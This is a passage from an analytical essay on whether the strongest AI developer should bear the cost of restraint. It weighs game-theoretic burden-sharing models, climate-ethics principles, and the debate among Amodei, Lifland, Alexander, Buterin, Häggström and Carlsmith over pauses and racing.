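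All of these estimates come from the same group or its model, and that model has recently been wrong. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then at under 4%. The ranking of the measures is therefore more trustworthy than the number of days.

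The estimates can apply to the whole frontier only if rivals also hold back or trail by more than the delay. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait on its own. If OpenAI is level with Anthropic and doesn't wait, Anthropic may reach TED-AI four weeks later than it otherwise would, but the world's first TED-AI won't be delayed. Amodei proposes the 60- to 90-day wait as part of legislation, so it would bind the other American developers too, leaving China as the closest unrestrained rival. For this longer wait, Lifland also makes the generous assumption that it applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027.

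Even then, the projected delay to TED-AI of 3.5 to 5 months is longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag, and the year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain is about four times that lag. Unless Chinese developers slowed down too, they could take the lead before either measure had its full effect. How much this matters depends on how long safety research needs, and a lead of a few months is too short for what either Amodei or Lifland has in mind. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably an agreement with China.

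## Whether the strongest ought to bear the cost

A player's own benefit and cost determine whether it would act, but whether it should act also depends on how its choice affects everyone else. Suppose the leader's restraint costs it 60 and has a probability s of securing a good worth 100 each to the leader and a follower. Holding back alone benefits the leader only if s is above 0.6. But the good is worth 200 to the pair, so the leader's restraint raises their combined payoff whenever s is above 0.3. If s is 0.45, a selfish leader races, while one that gave the follower's interests equal weight would hold back.

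If ten parties each valued the good at 100, the second threshold would drop to 0.06. Most people whom advanced AI could harm don't develop it, so what a developer would do may differ greatly from what would be best overall.

### Efficiency

In the running example, the strong player would lose 60 fewer points by providing the same good than the other player would. This is the simplest argument for giving the strong player the job. It doesn't depend on what anyone deserves, but it does assume that a point lost by one player matters as much as a point lost by the other.

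Strictly, efficiency favours the player who gives up the least by holding back, not the one with the best ratio. When restraint might fail, whose restraint is more likely to work also matters. In the earlier example, the leader gave up 60 with a 70% chance of success, and the follower gave up 30 with a 20% chance. The leader's restraint is worth 140 − 60 = 80 to the pair, and the follower's only 40 − 30 = 10. The efficiency argument can therefore favour restraint by the leader even when the leader gives up twice as much. For AI, the argument depends less on the leader giving up little than on the leader's restraint achieving more.

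### Ability and responsibility

Philosophers have developed other arguments in the debate over who should pay to limit climate change. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* sets out the main principles. Under the polluter-pays principle, those who caused the problem pay in proportion to their contribution. Under the ability-to-pay principle, the wealthy pay in proportion to their wealth. Under a third principle, those who benefited from the activities that caused the damage pay.

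For rich industrial countries, these principles mostly agree. In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), Shue argued that three commonsense principles of fairness all imply that the rich industrial states should bear the initial costs. *The unavoidability of justice and order in international climate politics* describes two of Shue's grounds, historical responsibility and superior economic capacity. It also credits him with distinguishing the "subsistence emissions" of the poor from the "luxury emissions" of the rich.

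The UN climate convention of 1992 combines both grounds in one phrase, "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every state has a duty to protect the climate, but the duties aren't equal. The phrase doesn't settle what happens when the countries most responsible aren't the most capable. Governments with opposite aims have also appealed to fairness. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* notes that India insisted countries still lifting their people out of poverty shouldn't feel guilty about growth, while Donald Trump used fairness to defend leaving the Paris climate agreement.

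The polluter-pays and ability-to-pay principles conflict when a heavy polluter is poor. Caney (2009) argues that the polluter-pays principle has an important role but needs revising, and then considers ability to pay. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that Caney's resulting "hybrid view" requires very little of the poor even where they created the costs, and that it treats emissions that are easy to avoid like those that are hard to avoid.

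In AI, the burden of restraint might fall on a different developer depending on whether it is assigned by efficiency, ability or responsibility. If it is assigned by ability, it would tend to fall on a company with a large income from other business, such as Google. The developer that takes the most careless risks has the most responsibility, and it could be well behind the leader. The leader still has some extra responsibility, because rivals can copy its advances.

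AI also differs from climate change in that most of its danger lies ahead, whereas much of the carbon is already in the air. Responsibility here is therefore mainly a reason to stop creating a risk, and calling that restraint "volunteering" is slightly flattering. Someone who reports a power cut does the neighbours a favour, but a developer that stops endangering other people may only be doing what it already owes them. If so, its duty to stop doesn't depend on whether it is strong.

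### The incentive to stay weak

A rule that always gives the strong player the job rewards weakness. In the running example, the strong player ends up with 80 and the weak one with 100. Suppose the weak player could train until acting cost it 10 instead of 80. It would then have the better ratio and become the volunteer, so its payoff would fall from 100 to 90, while the other player's would rise from 80 to 100. The training would raise the pair's total payoff by 10 but leave the player who trained 10 worse off, even before counting the cost of training.

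A player who is already strong has an incentive to become weaker. If its cost rose from 20 to 90, the job would pass to the other player, who would do it for 80. The first player would gain 20 and the pair would lose 60. A developer could do something similar by borrowing heavily or promising investors rapid growth, then saying it can't afford to slow down.

A player who convincingly pretends to be weak does as well as one who is weak. For example, a player whose cost of volunteering is 10 can convince the other player that it is 80, and so keep the free-rider's payoff of 100.

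*Introducing Climate Ethics* (Blog of the APA, 2021) raises the same worry that assigning duties by ability to pay could discourage people from doing valuable things, such as consuming less, that would make them able to pay. It adds that if a duty does not depend on having caused the problem, it is less clear why anyone owes it.

How much a player gains by staying weak depends on how often the strong player acts. In Diekmann's Mannheim experiment, 84% of strong players acted in this version of the game, so free-riding was worth 84 on average, less than the 90 the weak player would have got by learning to do the job at low cost. Staying weak is the better choice only if the strong player acts more than 90% of the time.

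Developers who want to escape a duty of restraint are more likely to be tempted to exaggerate how much they would lose by it than to give up a lead in AI, which few would do just to escape the duty.

### Compensation

The player who acts doesn't have to bear the cost. If the weak player gives the strong one 10 points for acting, both end up with 90.

An equal split of the total also corrects the incentives. A weak player who cut its cost to 10 would raise the total to 190 and get 95 instead of 90. A strong player who let its cost rise to 90 would get 60 instead of 90.

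Compensation can also leave every player better off than taking turns. In the survey of fair burden-sharing over 63 imaginary rounds, participants wanted the weak players to act some of the time, which would earn each of the three players 4,590 coins. If the strong player acted every time and each weak player paid the strong player 210 coins, each of the three would earn 4,830.

The size of the payment can reflect responsibility. If the weak player had caused the problem, it might owe the strong player the full 20. The strong player would then have 100 and the weak player 80, still four times what the weak player would get by doing the job itself. Climate policy can also separate who acts from who pays. With tradable emission permits, countries cut emissions wherever that is cheapest, and the initial distribution of permits determines who pays.

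A player who expects compensation has a reason to overstate its cost. If the strong player reported a cost of 60 instead of its true 20, an equal split would give it a transfer of 30, and its actual payoff would be 110.

Compensation is also hard to defend if the developer had no right to create the risk. Paying a factory to stop poisoning a river rewards it for starting and gives other factories a reason to threaten to do the same. So whether a developer deserves payment for holding back depends on whether it is giving something up for others or just ceasing to endanger them.

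### Burning a lead and dropping out

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes two things people might ask of a leading developer. "Burning a lead" means slowing down while remaining ahead, and "dropping out of the race" means slowing down even if the developer falls behind.

The argument from strength applies best to burning a lead, because only a developer with a lead can do it and the sacrifice is limited. Dropping out can be a far greater sacrifice, and whoever stays in the race still poses a danger, so a duty to drop out needs some other basis. Carlsmith mentions several possibilities. A developer might refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will anyway, or it might follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow. It could also keep publishing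 safety research after dropping out.

Amodei argues that staying in front gives a company influence over its rivals, and that this influence outweighs the speed the company adds to the race. In recruitment, for example, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such reports, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

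Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race as well as to be careful, and its own standards are still "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of the practice's importance. Neither writer measures how much the example improves safety or how much it speeds up the race, and the argument depends on how those two effects compare.

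Amodei's other main argument is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This argument applies more to countries than to companies. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of the Chinese developers, so the argument can't by itself justify one American company in continuing. It is a stronger argument against a halt by the whole American industry.

Even there, the AI Futures Project disagrees. Lifland writes that the project thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to signal seriousness to China, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed set on racing, development would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. The stronger side would thus pause first without agreeing to bear the burden of restraint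 indefinitely. The value of the signal depends on how China would interpret it, and the Soviet reaction to Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is a discouraging precedent.

Häggström thinks slowing down isn't enough. He compares the developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop the car but instead offers to drive a little slower. In his view, anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, "and do so unconditionally". He therefore objects to Amodei's unwillingness to adopt the longer waiting periods unless competitors do the same.

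This principle is incomplete as a duty to delay disaster, because if two companies are equally advanced, one of them might not delay it by stopping. Häggström's conclusion is easier to defend as a prohibition on causing the disaster oneself, whatever anyone else does.

### Should a careful leader yield to careless rivals?

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a considered case in *Against SURA* that the strongest should not bear the burden of restraint. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of the view, under which companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, and their employees should quit.

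Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If neither happens, he wants the careful companies to get as far ahead as they can, use their lead to work on safety, and release their AI just before the careless ones catch up. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply that trying and failing to strike a bargain doesn't oblige the better side to surrender. He argues that Ukraine needn't lay down its arms just because war is evil, and that a country that would welcome mutual disarmament needn't scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

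An example from Carlsmith shows both the strength of this argument and its limits. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival will rush whatever happens, rushing too might lower the risk and lead to a world you prefer. But if neither country rushes, the risk falls to 10%.

The choice then depends on how bad a world led by the rival would be. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by your own side is worth 1, a world led by the rival is worth v, and going slowly leads to something halfway between the last two. Against a rival willing to wait, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, so waiting is better whenever v is above about 0.11. Rushing first therefore makes sense only for a side that considers its rival's victory almost as bad as extinction. Carlsmith compares this situation to a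 stag hunt, where assuming that the other side will defect can cause it to defect.

The less careful country has a similar reason to rush against a rival that won't wait. Winning is worth 0.4 to it and losing is worth 0.5v, so it prefers to win unless v is above 0.8. It may have this preference even if it knows its own AI is the more dangerous one. But it will probably think its own is safer, and Carlsmith lists that belief among the usual motives for racing.

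In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, bases his reply on this symmetry. He argues that Alexander's plan is in effect the same as cruder calls for American dominance, since both hold that AI is dangerous and that "we are the good guys", so we should get there first. He appeals instead to a principle he learned from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If three developers each follow Alexander's plan because they believe they are the most careful, at least two of them are wrong, and together they create the race they all fear.

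Despite the symmetry, one developer's claim to be more careful than the rest may be true, and embedded evaluators can check part of it. But the claim alone is weak evidence, because a careless rival would say the same. A promise to slow down at a stated point would be better evidence if outsiders could see whether the developer kept it.

Pace answers Alexander's analogies with others. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second militia arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second militia or arrest it too. The two sets of analogies differ mainly in how dangerous the careful side's own project is to bystanders. Nobody thinks a Ukrainian victory would carry a 50% risk of human extinction. Alexander's comparison would be much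 more persuasive if a careful developer's AI carried a 1% risk of extinction and its rival's carried a 60% risk.

Irving complains that Alexander attacks a weak version of the opposing view. If a lab's pause is conditional, the objection that pausing means yielding to worse rivals applies only to the ground the lab loses before it resumes.

### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement is factual. Mowshowitz summarises Alexander as holding that stopping alone makes sense only given some combination of four beliefs. Three are factual: that efforts to align AI will probably fail (at least in a race), that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help to bring about a pause. The fourth, that racing is wrong in itself, is moral. Mowshowitz doesn't think the list is exhaustive.

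| Question | Fact or value |
|---|---|
| Would rivals slow down if the leader did? | Fact |
| How much safer is the careful developer's AI? | Fact |
| How long does safety research need? | Fact |
| How bad would a world led by the rival be? | Both |
| Is causing a disaster worse than letting someone else cause it? | Value |
| Who should pay when ability and responsibility name different parties? | Value |

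Amodei and Häggström may be closer on values than Häggström's tone suggests. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible, and he did not make this conditional on what rivals do, which is nearly Häggström's principle. They differ over how likely disaster is, and perhaps over how likely it must be before a company has to stop. Alexander disagrees with Häggström more fundamentally, because Alexander would let a careful company go on building something dangerous if a worse company would otherwise build it.

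Values also affect how long any pause should last. Carlsmith describes an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers only people now alive. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, those who die during a delay miss that benefit. Another year of delay is then worthwhile, roughly, only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the ordinary risk of dying that year. If the ordinary risk is 1%, people should wait a year to cut the AI risk from 20% to 15%, but not to cut it from 5% to 4.5%. Bostrom finds that this reasoning supports a delay of a few years at most, even if the initial risk is very high. Carlsmith objects that ignoring future generations would be a glaring moral mistake. If their lives count too, even a half-point cut in the risk of extinction could justify waiting much longer.
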